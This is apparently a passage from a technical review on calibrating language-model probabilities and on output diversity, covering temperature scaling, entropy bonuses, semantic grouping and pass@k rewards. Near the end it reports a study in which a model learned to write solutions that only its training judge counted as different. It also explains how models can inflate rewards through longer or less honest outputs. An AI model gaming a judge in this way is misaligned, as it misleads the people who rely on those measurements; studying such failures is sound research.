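*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) discusses a result showing that, in one sense, temperature adds variety with the least change to the original distribution p. Among all distributions q with a given entropy, the one with the smallest KL(q‖p) is p at some temperature. The log score, however, penalises q by KL(p‖q). For a given higher entropy, the distribution that minimises this penalty is the optimum of the confidence penalty. The two methods agree when there are only two answers, because the entropy then fixes the split.

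### Repairing an overconfident model

If training has left a model with probabilities proportional to p^(1/α), a temperature of 1/α cancels the exponent and restores p exactly. For example, preference training with a KL penalty of α = 0.1 and a neutral reference model turns an 80% preference into 99.9999%, and a temperature of 10 turns it back into 80%.

Changing the temperature exactly restores honest probabilities only if training raised them all to the same power. Suppose training squared a model's odds on mathematics questions but left its history probabilities honest. Setting T = 2 corrects the mathematics probabilities but changes an honest 80% on a history question to 67%.

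Accuracy rewards don't sharpen probabilities by a constant power, so no single temperature exactly undoes the sharpening, though one comes fairly close when there are only two answers. With a calibrated reference model and a KL penalty of 0.1, the temperature that restores the true probability is 6.0 for a 55% answer, 5.7 for a 70% answer and 4.6 for a 90% answer. Using 5.7 in all three cases gives 55%, 70% and 86%. A single temperature works less well with three answers. If their true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, restoring the ratio of the first two takes a temperature of 5.3, and restoring the ratio of the last two takes 2.8.

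Since nobody knows the exponent in a real model, developers fit T to questions with known answers, usually by minimising the log loss. Mattei and Loureiro show that this problem is easy and has a single best temperature as long as the model gets at least one question wrong. At that temperature, the average log loss equals the average entropy of the predictions, as it would if the predicted probabilities were correct. If the model gets every question right, the best-fitting temperature is zero. This can happen by luck when the set of questions is small, and the fit then makes overconfidence worse.

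### From one early experiment to current models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tried changing the temperature of a model trained with human preferences. The model was very poorly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations. They described the test as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause distortions that no temperature could remove.

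Later models have needed quite different temperatures. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) asked six open models whether to flag about 1,400 pieces of text as harmful. The best temperature ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that 3.3 was best for Gemma 3 12B on 40,000 two-option questions.

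In Hu's test, fitting one temperature per model cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 on items not used in the fit. Changing the temperature couldn't change any decisions, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of the harmless texts. That model was right on only 54% of items, so its confidence has to average about 54% to be calibrated. Its adjusted probabilities are therefore more honest mainly because they reflect accuracy little better than chance. With two options, temperature also doesn't change how items rank by confidence, so a moderator who sends the least confident half to a human reviewer sends the same half before and after the adjustment.

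Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fitted a separate temperature to each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam. The average ECE fell from 23.7% to 9.7% for Gemma 3 12B and from 16.4% to 8.7% for Qwen3 8B. The remaining errors are large partly because each subject had few questions for fitting its temperature.

Their own method needs no answer key. It chooses the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to those of a pretrained model, which are usually better calibrated. It uses only questions on which the two models choose the same answer, because when they disagree, the pretrained model's confidence applies to a different answer and can badly distort the fit. For example, if the pretrained model gives the post-trained model's choice less than an even share of the probability, the best-fitting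 temperature for that question is infinite. The method reduced ECE to 8.6% for Gemma and 8.4% for Qwen3. It also worked with models from different developers, lowering the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-4o on medical questions from 21.2% to 7.0% with a pretrained Gemma model as the reference.

Luo and colleagues also measured calibration at three training stages of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which in effect tests Kadavath and colleagues' warning. The model's ECE on the medical questions was 14.9% after fine-tuning, 25.1% after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 25.2% after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The fitted temperatures reduced these to 4.6%, 5.4% and 6.0%. But the last stage barely changed the model's calibration, so this is a weak test of what intensive reinforcement learning can do.

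### When the questions change

A temperature fitted to one kind of question often fails on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested each of four preference-trained models on multiple-choice questions, with a temperature fitted either to similar questions or to data from another domain.

| Model | ECE, no adjustment | ECE, similar questions | ECE, another domain |
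|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tulu) | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

The transferred temperature worked for OLMo, helped Mistral a little and made the other two models worse than no adjustment. Wang and colleagues likewise found that a temperature fitted on validation data typically failed to improve calibration in other domains. This would be expected if training sharpens some subjects more than others. Poor transfer between subjects matters more for a chatbot than for an image classifier, because its users can ask about anything.

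Jin and colleagues instead adjust the model during fine-tuning. Their method learns a scale and a shift for every token in the vocabulary to maximise the entropy of the predictions, while the network itself continues to minimise the log loss. On the transfer test it reached an ECE of 0.105 for Llama and 0.082 for Mistral, although Mistral's accuracy fell from 60% to 52%. When similar questions were available for fitting, a plain temperature was far better for Llama, with an ECE of 0.022 against 0.175 for their method.

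### Training at one temperature and sampling at another

A temperature inside the training loss does no harm if the model keeps it. Suppose the software divides the scores by τ and then applies the log score. The best result is a model whose probabilities at temperature τ equal p. If developers later sample at temperature T, they get a distribution proportional to

p^(τ/T).

The effect on probabilities depends only on the ratio of the training temperature to the sampling temperature. If a model is trained at τ = 2, sampling it at τ = 1 turns an 80% chance into 94%, and sampling it at τ = 2 gives the honest 80%. More commonly, a model is trained at τ = 1 and sampled at τ = 0.7 to make its text tidier, which turns an 80% chance into 88%.

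Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, included the sampling temperature in one of their training losses. They fine-tuned 12 models to draw a random number from a distribution named in the prompt, such as a bell curve with a given mean and width. On kinds of distribution not seen in training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. No sampling temperature made the original models as accurate. One reason is that temperature doesn't change how a model ranks the possible next tokens. A model that favours 7 when asked for a random number from 1 to 10 still favours 7 at every finite temperature.

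### One token or the whole answer

Most of the successful repairs above involve single-token answers, such as the letter of an option. For longer answers, "temperature" can mean two different operations. Standard software applies it to each token in turn. The other operation raises the probability of each complete text to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1 over all texts.

Suppose a model begins with answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A has one possible continuation, and B has four equally likely ones, so each complete text that starts with B has a probability of 10%. The table shows how often the model gives answer A.

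| Temperature | Each token in turn | Whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 90% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 55% | 38% |

At T = 2, the token rule gives A a weight of √0.6 and B a weight of √0.4, regardless of what follows. The whole-text rule leaves A's weight at √0.6 but raises B's to 4√0.1, because it adds the weights of B's four continuations.

The difference between whole-text and per-token temperature matters when trying to undo the effect of preference training, because the optimum of that training sharpens the distribution over whole responses. If training squares the probabilities of the five texts in this example and renormalizes them, A rises from 60% to 90%. Applying T = 2 to whole texts restores A to 60%, but applying it to each token gives 75%. Changing only the first token's temperature could restore 60% here, but the same temperature would be wrong for prompts with different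 numbers of continuations.

Applying temperature to whole texts is impractical at sampling time because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text. With Slocum and colleagues' method, the model instead learns an equivalent rescaling during training.

Raising the temperature token by token doesn't guarantee more variety. Mattei and Loureiro give a two-token example in which a higher temperature lowers the entropy of the complete text. As another example, suppose a model writes one of 100 equally likely stories 90% of the time and gives a fixed refusal the other 10%. At T = 2, the refusal rate rises to 25%, and the entropy of the output falls from 4.5 to 4.0 nats because the model writes stories less often.

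When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it, and raising the sampling temperature has no simple effect on that sum. The model's stated confidence may barely change. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* varied a forecasting model's temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. Agreement between its samples fell from 66% to 30%, but up to a temperature of about 1.6 its stated confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy near 37%, and the model was overconfident at every setting.

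### Why heating often fails to widen a model's range

Developers who raise a model's temperature want more of the good answers it rarely gives. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) uses two measures to distinguish this from added randomness. Precision is the share of the model's output that is plausible, and recall is the share of plausible texts that the model covers. Raising the temperature usually lowers precision, and the paper shows that it often fails to increase recall.

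Raising the temperature also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. At most points in a text only a few tokens can come next, but a network gives every token some probability. Suppose 20 acceptable tokens share 99.9% of the probability equally, and the other 99,980 tokens share 0.1% equally. At T = 1.2 the unacceptable tokens get 1.3% between them, at T = 1.5 they get 15%, and at T = 2 they get 69%. Each one is still very unlikely, but there are thousands of times as many unacceptable tokens as acceptable ones. The errors also accumulate over a long text.

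Verine and colleagues prove that, as the temperature rises, an upper limit on both precision and recall falls towards the fraction of all possible token sequences that are plausible, which is tiny. They then analyse a model that gives too little probability to some acceptable tokens at one position and too much to unacceptable tokens at another. Raising the temperature corrects the first fault but worsens the second. Recall can therefore rise at first, but it falls beyond some temperature if the vocabulary is much larger than the set of acceptable tokens or the model is already close to the true distribution.

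Their experiments follow this pattern. When they trained a model to write multiplication problems, recall rose with temperature, then fell to zero. On stories and competitive programming, recall improved little or not at all before falling. Slocum and colleagues saw the leak directly when a DPO-trained model's two-sentence stories filled up with non-words and fragments of code at a temperature of 1.4.

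Verine and colleagues propose training for coverage instead. One of their losses multiplies each token's log loss by q^(1−α), where q is the model's probability for that token. The software treats this weight as a constant during differentiation. When α is above 1, rare tokens count for more. This amounts to the 1/q^a weighting described earlier, with a = α, so the optimum is proportional to p^(1/α), the same distribution an honest model would produce at temperature α. For a perfect learner, training with the new loss at α = 1.4 therefore gives the same distribution as ordinary training followed by raising the temperature to 1.4. Both turn an 80% chance into 73%.

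The advantage of the loss must therefore come from imperfect learning. Heating acts on all the probabilities the network has learned, including those it leaks to unacceptable tokens. The loss is applied to training data in which such tokens seldom appear, so it flattens the distribution over acceptable tokens without rewarding the rest. Cooling an ideal model trained with the loss to temperature 1/α restores the honest probabilities p.

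On story writing, this loss raised a 1-billion-parameter model's recall from 8.9% to 11.9% but lowered its precision from 81% to 54%. A more elaborate loss from the same paper raised recall to 12.6% without changing precision. Verine and colleagues report that their losses can be less stable in training than the ordinary log loss.

### Cutting off the unlikely tokens

A common remedy for the leak is to forbid unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, such as 0.9. Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. All three set the probabilities of the excluded tokens to zero and rescale the others.

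If an outcome that the cut-off removed can happen, the expected log score is minus infinity. Suppose the true chances are 70%, 25% and 5%. Top-p at 0.9 reports 74%, 26% and 0%, which raises the expected Brier loss by only 0.004. No adjustment of the model's own probabilities can make the cut-off output equal the truth here, because those probabilities would have to equal the true chances, and top-p at 0.9 would then discard the 5% outcome.

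The effect of a cut-off compounds over a long text. If it removes 1% of the genuine probability at each step, only 37% of genuine 100-token texts can still appear. How much of the removed probability is genuine depends on the kind of text. Verine and colleagues used a strong model to estimate how many tokens are plausible at each step. In competitive programming, about 0.03% of the vocabulary held 90% of the probability. In stories, reaching 90% took about 4% of the vocabulary and reaching 99% took 25%, so a cut-off at 0.9 may discard many words that a human writer would use.

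A cut-off that removes only impossible tokens brings the distribution closer to the truth, so it can improve text sampled at a high temperature. But while someone who knows T can undo a temperature change and recover the original probabilities, they can't undo a cut-off, because an outcome reported as zero might have had a probability of 5% or one in a billion. Developers who want both coherent text and usable probabilities can record the probabilities before applying the cut-off.

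## Does it matter whether diversity is counted over wordings or meanings?

When the reward is the logarithm of the true probability, an entropy bonus of strength 1 makes a model's probabilities honest for whichever outcomes the entropy is computed over. Developers normally compute entropy over complete texts, but users want honest probabilities for answers. Because one answer can be worded in many ways, a bonus that is exactly right for texts can produce the wrong probabilities for answers.

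### Counting wordings

Suppose a question has two possible answers, with true probabilities of 80% and 20%. The first has one natural wording and the second has four. Each wording's reward is the log of its answer's true probability, so the first answer's wording gets ln 0.8 and each of the second answer's wordings gets ln 0.2. With an entropy bonus of strength 1 over wordings, the best probability for each wording is proportional to e raised to its reward, which is 0.8 for the first answer's wording and 0.2 for each of the others. The four smaller weights add up to 0.8, so the model gives each answer half the time.

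In general, if answer a has true probability pₐ and nₐ equally good wordings, the model's total probability for it, Qₐ, is proportional to nₐpₐ. The extra factor comes from splitting the entropy into two parts:

H(texts) = H(Q) + Σ QₐHₐ,

where Hₐ is the entropy of the wordings given answer a. Its maximum is ln nₐ, so the model in effect earns ln pₐ + ln nₐ for that answer. The factor grows quickly with length. If an answer has ten places where either of two synonyms would fit, it has 1,024 wordings. Against a rival with one wording and a true probability of 80%, it would get 99.6% of the probability instead of 20%.

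Adjusting the strength of the bonus doesn't solve this. A strength of 0.5 happens to restore 80/20 in the four-wording example, but would produce 94/6 if each answer had only one wording. The agreement penalty has a similar weakness. If two samples count as agreeing only when their texts match exactly, the optimum in the same example is 68/32.

The remedy is to compute entropy over answers, or equivalently to subtract the wording term Σ QₐHₐ from the entropy of texts. In reinforcement learning, a sampled text then earns a bonus of −ln Qₐ, based on the total probability of its answer, where the usual bonus is −ln q(t), based on the probability of the text t itself. This makes the optimum 80/20 but leaves the choice of wording open, so something else has to keep the text fluent. One option is to maximise the average of

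ln pₐ − ln q(t) + ln π(t|a),

where π(t|a) is the reference model's probability of wording t given that it answers a. The optimum is q(t) = pₐπ(t|a), which combines honest answer probabilities with the reference model's way of phrasing them.

With the ordinary KL penalty, the number of wordings already has no effect, because only the reference model's total probability for each answer affects the result. Soft Preference Learning restores most of that effect by weighting entropy more heavily than closeness to the reference model. With a weight of 1 on entropy and 0.1 on closeness, and a reference model that favours neither answer and uses the four wordings equally, the 80% answer gets 53%.

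Pretraining avoids the problem because, if a model gives every text its true probability, the probabilities of an answer's wordings add up to the true probability of that answer. An answer-based reward goes wrong because it credits each of the four wordings with the answer's full 20%, when each should get 5%.

Preference data can introduce the same error earlier, when developers fit the reward model. Suppose the first answer has one wording and the second has four. Raters care only about the answer, and 80% prefer the first to any wording of the second. From those pairwise results, the Plackett–Luce model predicts that only half of them would choose the first answer from all five texts. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study a related fault, in which adding near-duplicate responses to the comparison data changes the rewards that the standard method learns.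 They prevent this by weighting each response according to its similarity to the others. With those rewards, an entropy bonus over texts would still count each wording separately.

### When most texts are meaningless

An entropy bonus over texts also rewards a model for spreading probability over gibberish. Xiao and colleagues saw this problem when they trained models with the exact regulariser that their preference matching theorem requires. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,343.56 on its own responses, against about 7 after standard training with a KL penalty. A model that chose every token with equal probability from about 2,344 candidates would have the same perplexity. The effect on Llama-2-7B was much smaller, with a perplexity of 7.15 against 5.48.

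Xiao and colleagues suspect that the reward model gave too much weight to meaningless text. This is hard to avoid because meaningless responses far outnumber acceptable ones. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens. If 50 of them are acceptable at each step of a 100-token response, meaningless responses outnumber acceptable ones by a factor of about e^691. Their rewards must then be about 691 points lower for acceptable text to get even half the probability. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 4.6 points already means that raters prefer one response 99% of the time. A reward model can't learn gaps of hundreds of points from comparisons between readable responses.

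Their repair, conditional preference matching, uses the reference model to decide which text is meaningful. Text whose reference probability π reaches a threshold gets the full entropy bonus, −ln q. Text below the threshold gets −ln(q/π), the ordinary KL term, which penalizes unlikely strings. They prove that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences among the responses that reach the threshold. The proof applies the threshold to whole responses, but the values they tested, from 0.1 to 0.5, make sense only for single tokens, since hardly any long response has a probability that high. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the version they seem to have trained.

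They sampled two responses to each test prompt and compared the trained model's relative probabilities for the pair with those implied by the reward model. The preference divergence in the table is the average KL divergence between these two distributions.

| Model and training | Preference divergence | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
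| Llama-2-7B, conditional | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard | 1.16 | 6.81 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional | 0.68 | 7.08 | 229 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by 29% and 41%, and the text stayed readable. These runs used thresholds of 0.3 for Llama and 0.5 for OPT. A threshold of 0.1 allowed more low-probability text and raised OPT's perplexity to as much as 20.82.

Entropy fell in both models even though the method rewards it. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on more likely responses. Response length could also explain the drop. The reported entropies are probably averages per token, since they are so small. Multiplying them by length gives a total for Llama of roughly 200 after conditional training, compared with 113 after standard training. A model can increase its entropy bonus without considering more answers by writing longer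 responses, which can be worded in more ways.

Studies of reasoning models also find that entropy bonuses work worse on long outputs. In *TRE* (2026), mild bonuses helped when the maximum output was short but did harm as the limit rose. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a strong bonus turned coherent solutions into largely meaningless tokens. During training, high entropy spread from a small fraction of tokens that steer the reasoning, such as "Once" and "Then", to nearly every token. The paper tentatively explains this as a chain reaction, in which uncertainty about one token creates uncertainty about the next.

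### Grouping answers by meaning

Computing entropy over answers requires deciding which responses give the same answer. This is easiest when the answer is a number. For most of their mathematics tests, Nakkiran and colleagues extracted the final answer by pattern matching and standardised its format. For other questions, they had a second language model reduce each response to a short answer and group the results.

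Another common method is semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023. As *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the evaluator samples several responses, puts two in the same group if each entails the other, and computes the entropy of the groups. A group's probability can be its share of the samples. If the model's token probabilities are available, it can instead be the combined probability of the group's texts, divided by the total for all sampled texts. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) replaces the entailment test with distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Other methods use a language model as the judge, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes as more flexible.

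Requiring entailment in both directions can split one answer into several groups, as *Addressing Uncertainty in LLMs to Enhance Reliability in Generative AI* (2024) points out. For example, "Paris, on the Seine" entails "Paris", but "Paris" doesn't entail the longer answer. Suppose a calibrated model gives its top answer 70% of the time and another answer 30%. If the grouping splits the top answer into 40% and 30%, measured entropy rises from 0.61 to 1.09 nats. Measured confidence drops to 40%, so the model looks badly underconfident if a grader still marks the top answer correct 70% of the time.

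Merging different answers has the opposite effect. Suppose a calibrated model divides its probability 50/30/20 among three years, and the grouping treats the first two as the same answer. Entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.50 and confidence rises to 80%. If the grader checks only the most common year, accuracy is still 50%, so the model looks overconfident. But if the grader also treats the two years as the same, accuracy rises to 80% and the calibration test doesn't detect the grouping error. In the extreme case, a grouping that treats all answers as equivalent makes every model perfectly calibrated, with confidence and accuracy both at 100%. A low calibration error therefore means little unless the groups separate the answers that users care about.

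Grouping errors do more damage in training, because the rule about wordings then applies to the false groups. If a judge mistakenly splits the 20% answer into two groups, an entropy bonus over those groups moves the optimum from 80/20 to 67/33.

Small samples cause a separate error because they miss rare answers. McCabe and colleagues found that the usual entropy estimate from 10 samples is too low on average, judged against an estimate from 100 samples. They adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If 10 samples contain five meanings and three of those appear only once, the basic version estimates that about 30% of the meanings are missing and that the true number is about seven. Their adjusted entropy estimate had a lower average squared error than the usual one in all 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. However, the adjustment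 relies on grouping answers correctly by meaning. Wrongly split paraphrases look like extra meanings that appear only once, which would raise the estimated number of unseen answers.

Even correct grouping doesn't guarantee honest probabilities. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, describes a model that, given a medical prompt, puts 45% on "urgent review" and 15% on "immediate escalation". Rewording the prompt changes these to 20% and 40%, but the total for the shared meaning stays at 60%. Checking against known cases might still show that when the grouped probability is 60%, the patient's condition is urgent 51% of the time.

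Rewording a question can change the grouped total as well. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, sampled 16 responses per question from a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model and grouped them with a language-model judge. The resulting confidence differed by 16 percentage points on average between two phrasings of the same question. On hard factual questions, grouped samples still had a much lower root-mean-square calibration error than stated confidence (0.25 against 0.78). Confidences in the different answers to one question should add up to 1. Shares of grouped samples do so automatically, but stated confidences missed that total by about 5 on average because the model rated so many of its answers nearly certain.

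### Different solutions or different phrasing?

On mathematics problems, developers often want a model to try several methods even when all of them lead to the same answer. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach-level diversity. Two correct solutions use different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, problem setup, or viewpoint, such as coordinate geometry versus classical geometry. This variety does not indicate how uncertain a model is about the answer, since it can be sure of the result and still reach it in several ways.

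Lee and colleagues had 17 annotators judge 80 pairs of correct solutions, with two annotators for each pair. The annotators agreed on 80% of pairs overall, but on only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85% of pairs, and on 62 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed. With its early instructions, the judge often split a single approach over differences in notation or formatting, so the researchers told it to merge doubtful cases.

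Standard measures of diversity did poorly by comparison. Lee and colleagues tested two of them, one based on shared word pairs and one on embeddings, by rewriting solutions without changing the approach. Small changes in wording or notation were enough to make two solutions with the same approach score as further apart than two with different approaches. Five measures usually distinguished a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but were much less reliable at distinguishing two approaches from three.

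The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using either GRPO or one of three methods that also reward differences between samples. The table shows the average number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions, across 150 problems that each allow at least three approaches.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 2.30 | 1.96 |
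| GRPO | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Reward for varied embeddings | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Reward for varied wording | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Reward for varied equations | 1.88 | 1.57 |

Every form of training reduced the number of approaches. When Lee and colleagues repeated the 3B runs with three random seeds, the diversity rewards did not beat GRPO by more than the variation between seeds. The reward for varied wording did increase the variety of wording later in training, but 80.6% of that gain came from phrasing the same approach in different ways.

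Losing approaches hurts performance. Lee and colleagues gave the instruction-trained version of the 3B model outlines of different approaches and compared sets of 16 solutions. Majority voting was right on 58.1% of problems when all 16 followed one approach and on 64.9% when they covered four. Pass@16 rose from 81.7% to 86.2%.

Directly rewarding the use of different approaches also failed. Lee and colleagues used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge during training and gave correct solutions a larger reward when fewer others shared their approach. According to the GPT-5.2 judge, which took no part in training, the 3B model ended with between 1.43 and 1.50 approaches, fewer than with GRPO. In the version that ended at 1.43, the number fell by 38% according to GPT-5.2 but by 18% according to the Qwen judge, because the model had learned to write solutions that only the Qwen judge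 counted as different.

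## What happens to probabilities when sets of varied answers are rewarded?

Developers often draw several answers to a question and keep the best one, so they also train models on rewards that score a whole set of answers. These rewards can favour variety even without an entropy bonus, because a second copy of an answer adds little to a set. They seldom produce honest probabilities, because the probabilities that make a set most useful usually differ from the true ones and change with the size of the set.

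### At least one correct answer in k

The best-known reward for sets is pass@k. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) defines it as 1 if at least one of k samples agrees with the reference answer and 0 otherwise, averaged over pairs of questions and reference answers. For questions that the model can't tell apart, such as the 1,000 bridge questions, pᵢ is again the share on which answer i is correct and qᵢ the probability that the model gives it. All k samples miss answer i with probability (1 − qᵢ)^k, so the expected reward is

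Σ pᵢ[1 − (1 − qᵢ)^k].

Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, solved the same problem for animals that spread out over patches of food without knowing where the others will go. At the optimum, a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer the model gives, so kpᵢ(1 − qᵢ)^(k−1) is equal for all of them. For k of 2 or more, this gives

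qᵢ = 1 − c/pᵢ^(1/(k−1)),

where c makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the formula gives the least likely answer a negative probability, the model should never give that answer, and c has to be recalculated without it. Collet and Korman prove that the resulting optimum is unique.

The table shows the optimum when three answers have true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| k | 60% answer | 30% answer | 10% answer | Best pass@k | Pass@k with honest sampling |
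|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 46% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 70% | 68% |
| 4 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 86% | 85% |
| 10 | 39% | 35% | 26% | 98.7% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 34% | 33% | 33% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

With two samples, the model gives the 10% answer no probability, because probability placed on the likelier answers adds more to the chance of a correct sample, even if one of them is repeated. With ten, the likelier answers are almost sure to appear anyway, so moving some probability to the 10% answer helps more. A model can therefore raise its pass@10 by making its probabilities less honest.

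When a question has only two possible answers, k = 2 gives exactly the true probabilities. Suppose the first answer is correct with probability p and the model gives it with probability q. Both samples miss with probability

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is the expected Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast, in the form where lower is better. With three or more answers the match breaks down, because the Brier score also penalises the squared probability of each wrong answer and pass@2 does not.

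For two answers and a larger k, the model's odds are the true odds raised to the power 1/(k − 1), the same effect as a temperature of k − 1. An answer with a true probability of 80% gets 67% at k = 3, 54% at k = 10 and 50.5% at k = 64. Someone who knew k could in principle recover the true probability. But an answer with a true probability of 90% gets 50.9% at k = 64, and telling 50.5% from 50.9% takes tens of thousands of samples. The distortions at different k can also cancel, since MaxRL's objective sums pass@k divided by k over every k, which gives the log score.

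Independent sampling wastes some of the set on repeats. In the example with three answers, two independent samples include the correct answer at most 70% of the time, while a list of the two most likely answers includes it 90% of the time. Multi-Answer RL, which trains a model to write several answers in one response, can avoid those repeats.

### Training on pass@k

Pass@k training multiplies the ordinary accuracy-training update for each question by k(1 − q)^(k−1), where q is the model's probability of a correct answer. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) describes this factor as a natural regulariser because it shrinks once the model is likely to succeed within k tries, which concentrates the updates on harder questions. *RSPO* (2025) gives the example of a model that succeeds half the time. Ten samples would all fail less than once in 1,000 attempts, so extra probability is more useful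 elsewhere. With k = 10, the factor is about 0.02 for that question, compared with 6.3 for one the model answers correctly 5% of the time.

A vanishing factor also means a weak incentive. The optimum for pass@100 is close to an even split, but an honest model already scores over 99.99% in the example above, so training would hardly change its probabilities. How far pass@k training flattens a real model's probabilities therefore depends on k, the model's starting probabilities, and the length of training.

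*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) compares runs that trained the same model on 12,000 mathematics problems with k set to 1, 4 or 8. When pass@k was measured over a range of k, the best result at each value came from the run whose training k was equal or closest to it, as one would expect if each k has its own optimum.

Training on pass@k can also lower accuracy on a single attempt. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) traces this to the extra weight that pass@k puts on questions the model seldom solves. The same network answers every question, so an update that helps with the hard ones can make the model worse at the others. Single-attempt accuracy can fall even without this interference, because a model that maximizes pass@k spreads its samples over several answers. At k = 10 in the table, one sample from such a model is correct only 37% of the time, compared with 60% for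 a model that always gives the likeliest answer.

Pass@k values variety only where the model is uncertain. Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, consider one prompt with a fixed test of correctness. If a sample passes with probability u, pass@k is 1 − (1 − u)^k, which is highest when u is highest, whatever the value of k. The best policy can therefore repeat a single passing answer. To keep the samples varied, they require a minimum entropy, and they limit how implausible the text may be under the original model. The best sampling rule is then proportional to

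(p·e^(ηV))^(1/T),

where p is the original model's probability for a token, V measures how promising the text would be after that token, and η sets the influence of V. Under their rule for choosing the minimum entropy, the temperature T rises with k when the samples are already likely to include a success. The variety comes from the entropy requirement, since pass@k by itself would have allowed none.

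The same is true of max@k, which extends pass@k to graded rewards by scoring a set by its best member. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits this extension to Walder and Karkhanis. If a reward model always gives one story 0.9 and another 0.6, a set containing only copies of the first story has the highest possible max@k.

### Rewarding distance between samples

A developer can instead reward samples directly for being different from each other. The difference might be a gap between two numbers or a distance between two embeddings. Suppose a model loses the average distance between its samples and the true outcome, and gains w times the average distance between two of its samples. With dᵢⱼ for the distance between answers i and j, the expected reward is

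−Σ pᵢqⱼdᵢⱼ + w Σ qᵢqⱼdᵢⱼ.

At w = ½, this equals

½ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)(qⱼ − pⱼ)dᵢⱼ − ½ Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ.

The model can't affect the second sum, and the first is zero when q = p. The reward is therefore strictly proper if the distance makes the first sum negative for every other q, a condition called strict negative type. The ordinary distance between two numbers meets this condition and gives the continuous ranked probability score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, describe as meteorologists' most popular score for numerical forecasts. The energy score extends this score to vectors, with the distance raised to a power α between 0 and 2.

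The weight w on distance must be exactly ½ for the model to report the true probabilities. Suppose a parcel has a 25% chance of arriving on time, a 50% chance of arriving one day late and a 25% chance of arriving two days late. At w = ½ the model reports those chances. At w = ⅓ it gives the middle outcome 75%, and at w = ¼ or below it always outputs "one day late". At w = 1 the middle outcome gets 25%, and as w grows further the forecast approaches 50% on time and 50% two days late. Too much weight on distance favours the extremes because they are furthest apart, whereas too strong an entropy bonus would push the forecast towards a third for each outcome.

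The condition on the distance matters just as much. With squared distance, the half-weighted bonus exactly cancels the penalty for spread, so the score depends only on the average forecast. A model that always predicts "one day late" scores as well as an honest one. With cubed distance, splitting the forecast evenly between the two extremes scores 0.25 more than reporting the true chances.

Texts are often compared by the cosine distance between their embeddings. For embeddings scaled to length 1, this is half the squared distance, so a half-weighted bonus based on it rewards only a correct average embedding. The honest probabilities may be the only ones that produce that average when there are a handful of answers, but many distributions can produce it when there are more answers than embedding dimensions. Using the unsquared distance avoids this problem, provided that different answers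 have different embeddings.

A measure of distance between answers can also solve the problem of counting different wordings as different answers. If two phrasings of an answer are at distance zero from each other and equally far from every other answer, the reward depends only on their combined probability, so dividing that probability among more phrasings doesn't change it. This only works if the measure recognises paraphrases, which the embeddings in Lee and colleagues' tests often failed to do.

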